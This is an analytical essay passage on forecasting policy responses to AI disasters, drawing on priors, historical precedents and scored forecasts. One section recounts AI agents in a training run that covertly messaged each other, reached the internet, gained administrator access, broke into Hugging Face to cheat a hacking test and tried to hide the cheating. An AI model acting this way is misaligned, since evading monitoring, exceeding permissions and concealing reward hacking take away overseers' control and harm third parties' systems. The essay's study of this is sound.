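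Even after one disaster, the forecaster could rule out very little. The whole interval would move above one half only after five disasters, each followed by a strong response. Forecasters with different priors would also still disagree. In this illustration, the optimist starts as if three strong responses had already happened, and the pessimist as if three weak ones had.

| Prior | Mean of p with no disasters | After one strong response | After one weak response |
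|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Optimistic | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Pessimistic | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Some forecasts rely on a disaster to provoke a strong response before AI can do something worse. The chance of this is the chance that a disaster happens in time multiplied by p, the chance that it provokes a strong response, and both are unknown. Suppose far more dangerous systems are four years away. If the disaster rate is 0.1 a year and p is 0.2, the combined chance is 0.33 × 0.2, or about 7%. If the rate is 0.75 a year and p is 0.8, it is 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%. Four years without a disaster can't rule out either figure.

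### The peso problem

Economists use the term "peso problem" for a sample that lacks a rare event that matters. Mexico kept its currency at 12.5 pesos to the dollar from 1954 to 1976. For years, peso deposits paid more interest than dollar deposits to compensate savers for the risk of a devaluation, which worried them. The extra interest looked like free money as long as the exchange rate held. In August 1976 Mexico let the peso float, and it lost more than a third of its value within weeks.

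Suppose each year brings a 5% chance of a 40% devaluation. The expected loss is 2% a year, so two extra percentage points of interest are roughly fair. There is still a 60% chance that ten years pass without a devaluation, and an economist who studied only those ten years would conclude that savers had been irrational.

The AI record has the same gap. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the response is 3 in an ordinary year and 9 in a year after a disaster, and that one year in ten follows a disaster. The long-run average is 3.6, but a sample with no post-disaster years gives 3. More ordinary years would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 3.6.

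The peso problem can also make precautions look unnecessary. Mexican interest rates were high because investors expected a devaluation that had not happened yet. Some AI rules similarly guard against a disaster that may never happen, and as long as it doesn't, their drawbacks are easier to see than their benefits.

### The Hugging Face breach

The closest things to a test so far are two break-ins by OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The Hugging Face breach is the better documented. In May 2026, agents in a training run found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, neither of which OpenAI had enabled. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in July did not know how much the agents were communicating.

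In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) list OpenAI's missed chances to stop the test. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which researchers traced to agents using an improvised message board. Staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July another alert showed that agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI made partial repairs and resumed testing two days later.

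The agents were taking a test of hacking ability. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the breach. The agents looked for the answers elsewhere, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face between 10 and 13 July.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its models on 20 July and admitted it the next day. The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, and OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. OpenAI did not find and stop the last active copy of the research models until 29 July, 64 days after its staff first saw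 the warning signs.

### Inquiries, lawsuits and bills

The first bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, came two days after OpenAI's admission. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow them or shut them down, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and each violation could cost a developer up to $20 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. In September, representatives from both parties proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency write standards and guidelines for AI agents. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) still described Washington as slow to respond.

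By mid-September, the Senate had three AI bills, including Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence, but had not scheduled a vote on any of them (Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Kennedy, a Republican, then asked for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, but the Senate blocked it (Anadolu Agency (2026), in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). A single senator can defeat a request for unanimous consent, so we can infer little from this failure about how many senators would have voted for the bill.

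Josh Hawley, another Republican, opened an inquiry through the Senate subcommittee he chairs. In a letter, he gave Sam Altman until 1 October to answer 16 questions (Solender and Curi, 2026, *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*). Hawley called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless", but he also cited three Anthropic researchers who had said that week that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. The breach was therefore not the only cause of the inquiry. OpenAI told Kapko (2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*) that it had already investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

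Altman declined to testify at the subcommittee's hearing on 30 September, which Liu (2026) describes in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that helped investigate the breach, testified that the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating. Hawley argued that companies should pay for the damage their systems cause. Joni Ernst, a Republican, warned that China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

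State officials already had legal powers they could use. Fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI in early August to preserve its records (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). California then subpoenaed the company around the time news emerged of a Federal Trade Commission investigation into OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Delaware served its own subpoena a year after approving OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

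Two lawsuits go further. In one, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, asked a California court on 29 September to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the suit relies on a California law, in force since January, under which a defendant can't escape liability by arguing that its AI acted autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

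California itself sued on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and then obstructed the investigation. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation, the return of money people lost and an order against unfair business practices. OpenAI replied that the state is singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

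### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, another OpenAI agent got into Australian government websites, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. OpenAI revealed this only in September, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to members of parliament and described new internal safeguards (White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

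The Australian government ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. Sources give different impressions of how strong this response was. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presents mandatory reporting as already decided, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for "significant penalties". But Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation, which is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting. The government did not publish the review's findings. Any new laws would start in 2027.

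### Who had to do anything?

Despite all this activity, the two breaches had created very few new legal duties by early December 2026.

| Response | Legal effect by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bills in Congress | None, because none had become law |
| Hawley's letter and hearing | None on AI development, and Altman stayed away |
| FTC investigation | No public order restricting AI development |
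| California and Delaware subpoenas | OpenAI must provide information |
| Lawsuits by California and the nonprofit | No known ruling against OpenAI |
| Australia's 18 recommendations | None until the government acts on them |

The binding subpoenas required OpenAI to disclose information, not to restrain its systems. California also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents. OpenAI imposed the most burdensome restraint on itself when it paused some of its training without a government order. Both lawsuits rely on laws that California passed before the breach, so a count of new laws would leave out these lawsuits.

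### What a breach can teach about a disaster

The two breaches showed that people can notice an AI accident and investigate it. The first American bill and the first demands for evidence came within two weeks of OpenAI's admission. But nobody died, so no bereaved families were asking for a law, and politicians could wait for the results of an investigation without seeming callous. The breaches therefore don't show how society would react to mass deaths.

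The lack of new restrictions is therefore weak evidence about p. Suppose, for illustration, that a government that would respond strongly to a disaster has a 15% chance of passing a binding law within five months of a breach that kills nobody, and a government that would respond weakly has a 5% chance. Starting from even odds, seeing no such law lowers the probability of a strong response to 0.85/(0.85 + 0.95), or 47%. If Congress had passed a law, the probability would have risen to 75%, so observers would have learned much more.

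### The dispute over warning shots

Some people expect AI to cause smaller accidents before a large one, and expect these to persuade the public to support strict rules. Holly Elmore, founder of the advocacy group PauseAI US, rejects this hope. *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (Elmore, 2025) argues that a warning shot works only if people already have a worldview that lets them understand the event. They must also recognize it quickly, and the next step must be obvious.

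Elmore imagines an AI that kills several thousand patients in intensive care. Hospitals first blame power cuts or faulty software, rumors of murder spread, and by the time investigators find the true cause, much of the public has stopped paying attention. Elmore gives ChatGPT's launch as a personal example of a successful warning shot. It led Elmore to change careers, but only because years of thinking about language and AI had made its significance obvious. Campaigners should therefore spend the time before an accident explaining the danger.

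Stefan Torges replies with an idea from political science, that long periods of stable policy can end in bursts of change after a shock. ChatGPT did set off a burst of policymaking, even if little of it lasted. Torges agrees that using such moments takes a lot of groundwork. Another reader quotes the essayist Gwern, who considers the concept of a warning shot circular, since people call an event one only if it convinces them. A warning shot by definition comes before anything terrible has happened, so anyone who wants to carry on can treat it as proof that the danger was exaggerated.

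Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that a clear warning will come. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the book's online companion, argues that the damage AI does will not grow in proportion to its capability. Weak systems may do nothing unmistakably alarming, and a system strong enough to defeat humanity would not reveal itself with a clumsy attempt first.

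A disaster would therefore probably come from a fairly weak AI, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, AI companies could blame the terrorist and demand freedom to build better defensive AI. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that politicians who were ready beforehand could use a small catastrophe to ban superintelligence, much as American officials who already wanted to topple Iraq's government used the September 11 attacks. But they cite the response to COVID-19 as a reason to doubt that a large shock leads to sensible rules.

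*The Lemoine Effect* gives another reason why warnings may become less effective. It is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who drew ridicule for saying that one of the company's AI systems was sentient. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early, when others are right to dismiss it. Society then learns to ignore that alarm, even after the technology has advanced enough to justify it.

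Both sides agree that preparation matters and that nobody should wait for an accident. They differ mainly in how much they expect from a prepared public, and 2026 offers some evidence on each view.

Elmore's prediction of confusion was only half right about the Hugging Face breach. The culprit was clear within five days of the first announcement because OpenAI came forward, but the meaning of the breach was disputed. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can get around technical controls. Nguyen and colleagues see no evidence that anyone was unable to control the agents, and blame managers who ignored alerts. Someone who accepts OpenAI's account might want limits on dangerous capabilities, while someone who accepts Nguyen and colleagues' account might want ordinary liability for negligence. Congress had proposals for shutdown powers, technical guidelines and a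 ban on superintelligence, so there was no single obvious response to the breach.

The states responded quickly, which fits Elmore's view that groundwork matters, although the groundwork here was more legal powers than public understanding. But anyone looking back can find groundwork wherever the response was strong. A fair test would rate how prepared different governments were before an accident and then compare their responses.

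Yudkowsky and Soares described the response to warning signs up to August 2025 as a "collective shrug". They expected that it wouldn't be news when AIs tried a little harder to escape. This prediction failed in July 2026, when agents got out of their test environment and set off a Senate inquiry and several state investigations. Years of smaller alarms had not made officials indifferent. The breach also shows that systems too weak to cause a catastrophe can still give a conspicuous warning about loss of control.

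Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction about the wrong lesson was more accurate. OpenAI's first statement on the breach, in July, urged defenders to apply for access to its advanced models, which is close to the reaction they had imagined. But by late August, OpenAI was also writing about slowing the growth of capabilities when safeguards fall behind. It had traced the agents' behavior to specific problems, such as rewards for cheating and tasks with no safe way to give up. This diagnosis went further than Yudkowsky and Soares expected from an AI company, but was still far from NASA's understanding of the Apollo 1 fire, which they use as the standard.

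The breach may yet lead to a law. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, quotes an advocate who hopes the new Congress will pass the AI Kill Switch Act and a bill on reporting AI incidents. If Congress passes them in 2027, the breach will be only one possible cause. Voters will also have changed the majority in both houses, and a series of technology outages in November made people more worried about AI, even though the administration insists the outages were unconnected.

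## Can disasters in other fields fill the gap?

AI has had no disaster, but nuclear power, industrial chemistry and public health have had them. A forecaster can group AI with these other hazards in a reference class and use their history to choose a prior, instead of treating every probability of a strong response as equally likely. Statisticians call this borrowing information.

### How borrowing works

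Cancer researchers borrow information in "basket trials", which test one drug on several cancers at once. A rare cancer may supply only a handful of patients, too few to say much alone. Zhou and Ji (2024), in *Bayesian Methods for Information Borrowing in Basket Trials*, describe models that treat the cancers' response rates as draws from one common distribution, so that each cancer's estimate moves toward the overall average. In the simplest version,

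estimate = w × (own average) + (1 − w) × (family average), where w = σ² / (σ² + s²)

Here σ² measures how much the true rates differ between cancers, and s² measures the uncertainty in this cancer's own average. If all cancers respond alike, σ² is 0 and the family average replaces the cancer's own. If they differ greatly, w is close to 1 and the estimate is almost the same as the cancer's own average.

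AI is like a cancer with no patients in the trial yet. It has no average of its own, so its estimate is the family average, and σ² determines how far AI might be from that average. Zhou and Ji warn that σ² is hard to estimate from a small number of groups. Researchers who set it too low borrow too much from the other groups, and may conclude that a drug works on a cancer it doesn't treat.

Borrowing also requires exchangeability, which means that before seeing the results, the forecaster has no reason to expect a stronger response in one case than in another. *The FDA's adoption of Bayesian methodology* warns that borrowing can bias an estimate when the groups differ in ways that matter. For hazards, the differences that matter are those that affect the response. Two equally dangerous technologies can differ in who gets hurt, how clear the cause is, who profits from the technology and whether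 a safer substitute exists.

Two of the trials that Zhou and Ji review show how hard it is to choose the family. Larotrectinib targets a gene fusion that drives tumors in many parts of the body. Researchers pooled 55 patients with 12 types of cancer, and 75% of the patients responded. Vemurafenib also targets a single mutation found in many types of cancer, but it showed signs of working in only some of them.

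A forecaster who doubts that AI belongs in the family can borrow partially. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* describes a prior that allows for a poor fit:

prior = k × (vague prior) + (1 − k) × (prior from past cases)

The weight k is the probability that the new case doesn't fit the old ones. Suppose governments responded strongly to 16 of 20 past disasters, and then responded weakly to an AI disaster.

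| Prior | Mean probability of a strong response | After one weak response to an AI disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases only (k = 0) | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Half and half (k = 0.5) | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Vague only (k = 1) | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The half-and-half forecaster changes their mind about as much as the one who borrowed nothing from other fields. The weak response is also evidence that AI doesn't fit the family, so it raises k from 0.5 to 0.69. Until an AI disaster happens, though, forecasters can only guess the value of k.

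### Disasters that changed policy are easier to remember

The figure of 16 out of 20 could be badly wrong even if every case on the list is accurate. Suppose there were 100 disasters and governments responded strongly to 40. If people remember 16 of those 40 and 4 of the other 60, the remembered rate is 80% but the true rate is 40%. Remembering more disasters in the same lopsided way wouldn't correct the error.

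The remedy is to fix a definition and count every case that meets it, as the mass-shooting study did. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) did something similar for floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural hazards in 85 countries. It compared each country's deaths, economic losses, people affected and number of events in 2007–2011 with the country's own long-run averages. It then measured how much each country's policies for reducing disaster risk had improved by 2011–2015, using scores from 1 to 5 on 22 activities.

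Countries with more frequent or more severe disasters did not improve their policies more. The relationship was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. But 63 of the 85 countries reported some improvement, so anyone who picks a disaster and looks for reform afterward will find it about three times in four, whether or not the disaster contributed to it.

Similar shocks were also followed by very different results. Chile and Japan both suffered economic losses far above their long-run averages. Chile reported the second-largest improvement of all 85 countries, while Japan, after the 2011 earthquake, tsunami and nuclear accident at Fukushima, reported none.

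The study is limited as evidence about AI because governments scored themselves and reforms that took more than a few years would not appear in its results. Floods and storms are also familiar, whereas many people would learn something new from the first AI disaster. The results are a good reason not to assume that disasters usually cause reform, but we can't use them to estimate how likely an AI disaster is to do so.

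### Soares on COVID and risky virus research

In October 2022 Nate Soares based a pessimistic argument on a single case, the response to gain-of-function research after COVID-19. This research alters viruses and other disease agents in ways that can make them deadlier or more contagious, often to learn how a pandemic might start. COVID-19 had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, yet the United States was still funding such research and a global ban was not close.

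Soares considered stopping risky virus research a much easier problem than AI. A small number of scientists wanted to do the research, often with public money, and no large industry depended on it. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. Soares argued that if a real pandemic could not get governments to stop risky virus research, an AI warning shot would not get them to handle AI sensibly.

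Many readers replied that one case is weak evidence. Governments are large and uneven, and can fail at an easy task while managing a harder one. Readers listed apparent successes, including the repair of computers before 2000, the American program to secure Soviet nuclear weapons, the tracking of asteroids and the slow spread of nuclear weapons. Others doubted that such cases were good precedents. Chemical weapons had lost much of their military value by the time governments banned them, and both superpowers wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from other countries. AI is useful and profitable, so fewer governments will want to give it up.

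There were also reasons to think AI might go better than virus research. Officials already treated AI as a national security issue, and governments knew how to carry out some of the measures that campaigners wanted, such as sanctions and antitrust cases. A warning shot might also change how AI companies behave even if governments do nothing.

The most useful reply came from a reader with experience of policy work, who said that campaigners normally expect a significant reform to take six to ten years, with many failures on the way. Soares was writing less than three years into the pandemic.

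COVID was also an ambiguous warning about laboratories. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* reports that mainstream scientific opinion still favors a natural origin, while several US agencies lean toward a laboratory leak with low or moderate confidence. Someone who thinks the virus came from an animal market can blame the pandemic on poor preparation and see no reason to restrict research. A disaster clearly caused by AI might get a stronger response than COVID did.

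### What happened after October 2022

American policy on this research had already changed several times. In 2012, two papers showed that an altered bird flu virus could spread through the air between ferrets. In the summer of 2014, government laboratories exposed staff to anthrax, mistakenly shipped samples contaminated with bird flu and found forgotten smallpox. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function work, but the government paused funding for some of it that fall. New review rules in 2017 ended the pause.

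A pause followed minor accidents within months, while the pandemic at first slowed policy down. According to The New Atlantis, the government asked its biosecurity advisers in January 2020 to review the rules, but COVID diverted them to the emergency. They did not publish their recommendations until March 2023.

| Date | US policy on gain-of-function research | Years since March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
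| October 2022 | The 2017 review rules still apply | 2.6 |
| May 2024 | The Biden administration publishes a broader oversight framework | 4.2 |
| May 2025 | President Trump orders a suspension of federal funding for "dangerous" work and a replacement for the framework | 5.2 |
| July 2026 | A new policy prohibits federal funding for such work | 6.4 |

The Biden framework never took full effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that it was due to start on 6 May 2025, the day after Trump signed the order. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) gave officials 120 days to write a replacement, but they took more than 14 months.

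The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is a strong response by the standards of this field. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years, and an independent board must review borderline projects. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the policy the first explicit prohibition. But the policy doesn't ban privately funded work, which would require a new law, and it doesn't restrict most purely computational research. Research institutions have until January 2027 to set up their own review bodies.

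It is also debatable whether this is the sensible policy that Soares thought governments could not manage. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology's objection that the broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. There is also no global ban. Wain-Hobson welcomes the 2025 order in *Caring, the problem within* but notes that Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia had not followed.

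Soares's factual premise is therefore less accurate for the United States than it was, though not for the world. This removes a reason for pessimism about AI but gives little reason for optimism. Soares inferred failure in a hard case from failure in an easier one, but success in the easier case wouldn't show that the hard one will succeed. Wain-Hobson, who got much of what he wanted on viruses, still expects little control over AI because of the money invested in it.

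### What a lag of years does to a short record

The virus case shows how little an observer can learn from waiting two or three years. Suppose one kind of government never responds to a shock, while another always responds, after five years on average, with the same chance of acting each month until it does. The chance that the second kind has done nothing after 2.6 years is e<sup>−2.6/5</sup>, or about 0.59. An observer who starts with even odds and sees no response in that time should still give the responsive kind a probability of 0.59/(1 + 0.59), or 37%.

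A long lag also leaves time for elections. Three administrations governed between the start of the pandemic and the prohibition, and the final policy depended on which of them was in office. If Democrats had kept the White House in 2024, the Biden framework would probably have taken effect, and the response would have been a moderate one after five years instead of a much stricter one after six.

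The change of president doesn't explain everything, because Trump presided over both the end of the 2014 pause, before the pandemic, and the prohibition after it. In his 2025 order, he cites COVID-19 as having revealed the risk, which suggests that the pandemic mattered. But he also blames the Biden administration for lax oversight, and by then opinions about COVID's origin had split along party lines. The pandemic may have changed policy partly by changing what each party wanted, so its effect can't be cleanly separated from the effect of who governed.

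Any estimate from the four years since ChatGPT has the same confounder, and it will also count slow responses as no response.

### Nuclear accidents, the ozone hole and Ebola

Other well-known cases had quite different results.

| Event | Main response | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Stricter US rules and a new industry safety body, but no treaty | 9 months for the safety body |
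| Antarctic ozone hole, reported in May 1985 | Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals responsible | About 2 years |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Two treaties, on reporting nuclear accidents and on emergency help | 5 months |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | Non-binding international action plan | 6 months |
| Ebola in West Africa, 2014 | Calls for better coordination, but no new binding agreement | None before COVID |

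Three of these events were accidents at nuclear power plants, but they differed too much to form a uniform reference class. Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, released very little radiation and caused no immediate deaths. Foreign governments studied it, but the United States could fix the failures alone. Chernobyl spread fallout across Europe, and the Soviet Union did not warn its neighbors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already had nuclear experts, lawyers who could draft treaties and the Soviet Union as a member, so governments did not have to build an institution before agreeing on a treaty. Fukushima received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led to no comparable treaty.

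The ranking of these cases also depends on what counts as a response. Chernobyl looks strongest if we measure how quickly governments made treaties, but those two treaties did not restrict how anyone built or ran a reactor. After Three Mile Island, which led to no treaty, US regulators tightened training and emergency planning and approved no new reactors until 2012, and companies canceled many they had planned. A forecaster asking whether governments would restrain AI developers should give more weight to Three Mile Island, even though far fewer people were hurt.

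The ozone lag depends on which event it is counted from. The treaty came 13 years after Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. The chemical industry fought regulation for a decade. Much of the apparent speed after scientists reported the hole in 1985 was due to earlier work. The United Nations Environment Programme already had a framework for negotiations by then. DuPont, the largest American producer, had potential substitutes and came to support a treaty.

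Comparing such cases suggests five conditions that help a shock lead to an international agreement: a competent institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main powers' interests align, and a solution is ready. COVID met only some of these. The World Health Organization existed and the harm was worldwide, but the virus's origin was in dispute and the United States and China distrusted each other. Governments adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025 after more than three years of negotiation, but the United States did not join it, and it includes no direct power of enforcement.

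AI would do poorly on most of the five. It has no equivalent of the IAEA, investigators may struggle to tell whether a model, its developer or its user was at fault, and the United States and China are racing each other. OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal crossed a border and had a known culprit, but no international body was responsible for dealing with it.

The list of conditions is plausible but untested. Five conditions, each present or absent, make 32 combinations, and there are only about half a dozen cases. People also chose the conditions after seeing how the cases turned out, so a good fit is unsurprising. The list would be more convincing if it correctly predicted the responses to other disasters.

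### Is this the wrong reference class?

Another argument, made in 2026, is that AI shouldn't be compared with past disasters at all. Most disasters kill other people, so politicians can safely wait for one and act when the public demands it. A single AI disaster could kill everyone, including the politicians, and there may be no smaller one first. Leaders who understood this would treat AI as they treat a possible war with a rival power.

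On this view, people don't need to see a catastrophe, because they are inattentive rather than indifferent, and concern has grown very quickly since the start of 2026. Open letters and minor incidents can draw attention to the danger, and job losses could create the political will to stop AI even if no system ever escapes control. The closest precedent would be nuclear weapons, since governments understood their power before anyone had detonated one. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament, though they couldn't agree on the details.

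A reader replied that most people don't form beliefs this way. Beliefs have a large emotional component and change when something visceral happens. Learning from history is hard, and learning from abstract predictions is harder. But a realistic scenario, a film or even a video game might have the same effect as a real disaster.

The argument that leaders will protect themselves applies only once they believe they are in great danger, and it leaves open how they would come to believe that. COVID also counts against the argument. It put Britain's prime minister in intensive care in April 2020 and the American president in the hospital that October, and neither illness led to quick limits on risky virus research, though an infection that most people survive is a much weaker threat than extinction.

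The nuclear precedent weakens the argument, because governments understood the bomb before seeing it and responded by building it. Fear that Germany would build one first drove the American program, and the promised disarmament never came. If leaders see AI as both deadly and decisive in war, the same fear of a rival getting it first could make them develop it faster.

The events of 2026 offer some support to each side. Federal officials reacted to Mythos without mass deaths. But Anthropic could point to real security flaws that the model had found, which are more concrete than a prediction of human extinction. Trump also dismissed the broader warnings that AI executives gave in September.

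## How have forecasts based on part of this record fared?

People who made forecasts in 2023 or early 2025 had an even shorter record than the one available in December 2026. Comparing their forecasts with later events gives a rough idea of how misleading a partial record can be.

### Barnett's case for optimism

Matthew Barnett published *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed the order on AI safety. Barnett argued against an assumption common in stories about AI catastrophe, that society will miss the danger or do little about it. In one such story, written in 2022, someone uses AI to create a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. Stefan Schubert had found this implausible because people understand oil spills and don't expect one to lead to many more, but they would worry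 about harm from a new technology that grows more powerful every year.

Barnett thought 2023 had proved Schubert's point. Besides Biden's order, the evidence included the UK's safety summit, a warning from leading scientists that AI could cause extinction, an open letter calling for a pause, a congressional hearing, talk of legislation and heavy media coverage. All this had happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had little effect on the economy. But most of these events showed only concern, and only Biden's order required developers to do anything.

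Barnett predicted from these events that rules would become stricter and broader as AI became more capable and the public grew more afraid of losing control of it. When a critic pointed out that existing policies were weak, Barnett replied that the claim was about the trajectory, meaning how well society responds at each level of evidence and capability. Barnett was predicting that the response would improve as evidence and capability increased.

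Barnett gave three reasons to expect this: people think ahead and often listen to experts, AI will improve gradually enough for them to study its failures, and it is natural to care about not being killed by AI.

In the essay, Barnett also gave a 60–90% probability that before 2035 the United States would adopt AI safety rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. The rules might, for example, require developers to test a model in a simulated world or question it after altering its internal settings to make it "drunk". Assuming AI transformed the world before 2035, Barnett put the probability at 75–94%.

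Barnett was more worried about bad rules than about a lack of rules, and gave the example of a 1998 US copyright law that banned breaking digital locks, even by people who weren't copying anything unlawfully. Barnett therefore advised people concerned about AI risk to work on designing regulation well instead of campaigning for the public to demand it.

### What Barnett's critics said

One reader agreed that regulation had come sooner than many people expected, but thought Barnett was assuming success too early because the trend might stall or reverse. The reader called the UK summit's declaration vague, said it barely mentioned control of AI, and added that a sensible law could still leave a huge gap for open-source models. Another reader asked how often this much political talk had led to real action in the past, and suggested that governments might delay and weaken their plans, or turn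 to less serious risks, and then move on to the next crisis.

Critics also disputed the cause. Barnett inferred from the timing that better language models, rather than any special push by campaigners, had prompted the response. Several readers replied that campaigners had spent years making the concern respectable, so the arguments were ready when prominent scientists became worried. If so, rules might not tighten once campaigners eased off.

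Barnett answered that predicting a world without these campaigners had little value, because they would almost certainly keep intervening. That is a fair defense of the forecast but not of the advice, since whether campaigners can safely do less depends on what would happen if they did.

The warning about a reversal came true in less than 15 months, when Trump revoked the order at the top of Barnett's list. AI kept improving in 2025 while federal policy became looser, the opposite of what Barnett's trajectory implies. The state laws of late 2025 and the federal restrictions of 2026 fit that trajectory better.

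The forecast about deception is still open, with eight years to go. Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, were optimistic about it even after the federal retreat. In February 2026 they gave a closely matching question an 82% chance, according to Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*

### The 2023 forecasting workshop

Six months before Barnett's essay, a group of forecasters and experts was much more pessimistic. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) describes a two-day workshop run by the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the nonprofit behind the open letter calling for a pause. The organizers wrote four scenarios for 2030, ranging from one in which society successfully limits AI to one in which AI has wiped out humanity. Participants identified developments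 that could lead to each scenario, and the organizers turned these into forecasting questions.

About 20 people took part, but only five or six answered each question on average. The published forecasts are their medians.

| Prediction | Probability | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must report large training runs by 2026 | 15% | Arguably happened under Biden's order, which Trump revoked in January 2025 |
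| US limits on computing power for training by 2027 | 15% | Has not happened |
| API restrictions by 2027 | 7% | Have not happened |
| Three of the largest labs jointly commit to constrain development or deployment before 2027 | 50% | Debatable, because the White House accord of September 2026 sets only voluntary safety deadlines |
| Sam Altman publicly opposes racing by 2025 | About 25% | Endorsed a slowdown in September 2026, after the deadline |
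| The US and China sign a treaty on transparency about large training runs by 2030 | 16% | Open |

An API lets other software use an AI model. The restrictions would stop AI agents from using an API to improve themselves.

A single disputed outcome can decide whether the workshop looks good. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Take the first three predictions, and assume that no new limits arrive in the last weeks of 2026. If Biden's order counts as a reporting rule, the average score is

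(0.85² + 0.15² + 0.07²) / 3 ≈ 0.25

That is no better than answering 50% to every question. If the order doesn't count, perhaps because it was no longer in force in 2026, the first term becomes 0.15² and the average falls to about 0.02, which is excellent.

The workshop's main conclusion was that meaningful US action was unlikely before 2027. Aldred defines "meaningful" as reducing existential risk by more than a trivial amount. Nobody can measure this, so the conclusion is too vague to score.

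Participants expected an incident to make action more likely. They gave US limits on computing power by 2025 a 30% chance if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first and a 10% chance otherwise. The 30% forecast can't be scored, because no event by then clearly qualified and the breaches of 2026 came too late. It does show that participants thought limits would probably not follow in time even after such a catastrophe.

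### Three views from early 2025

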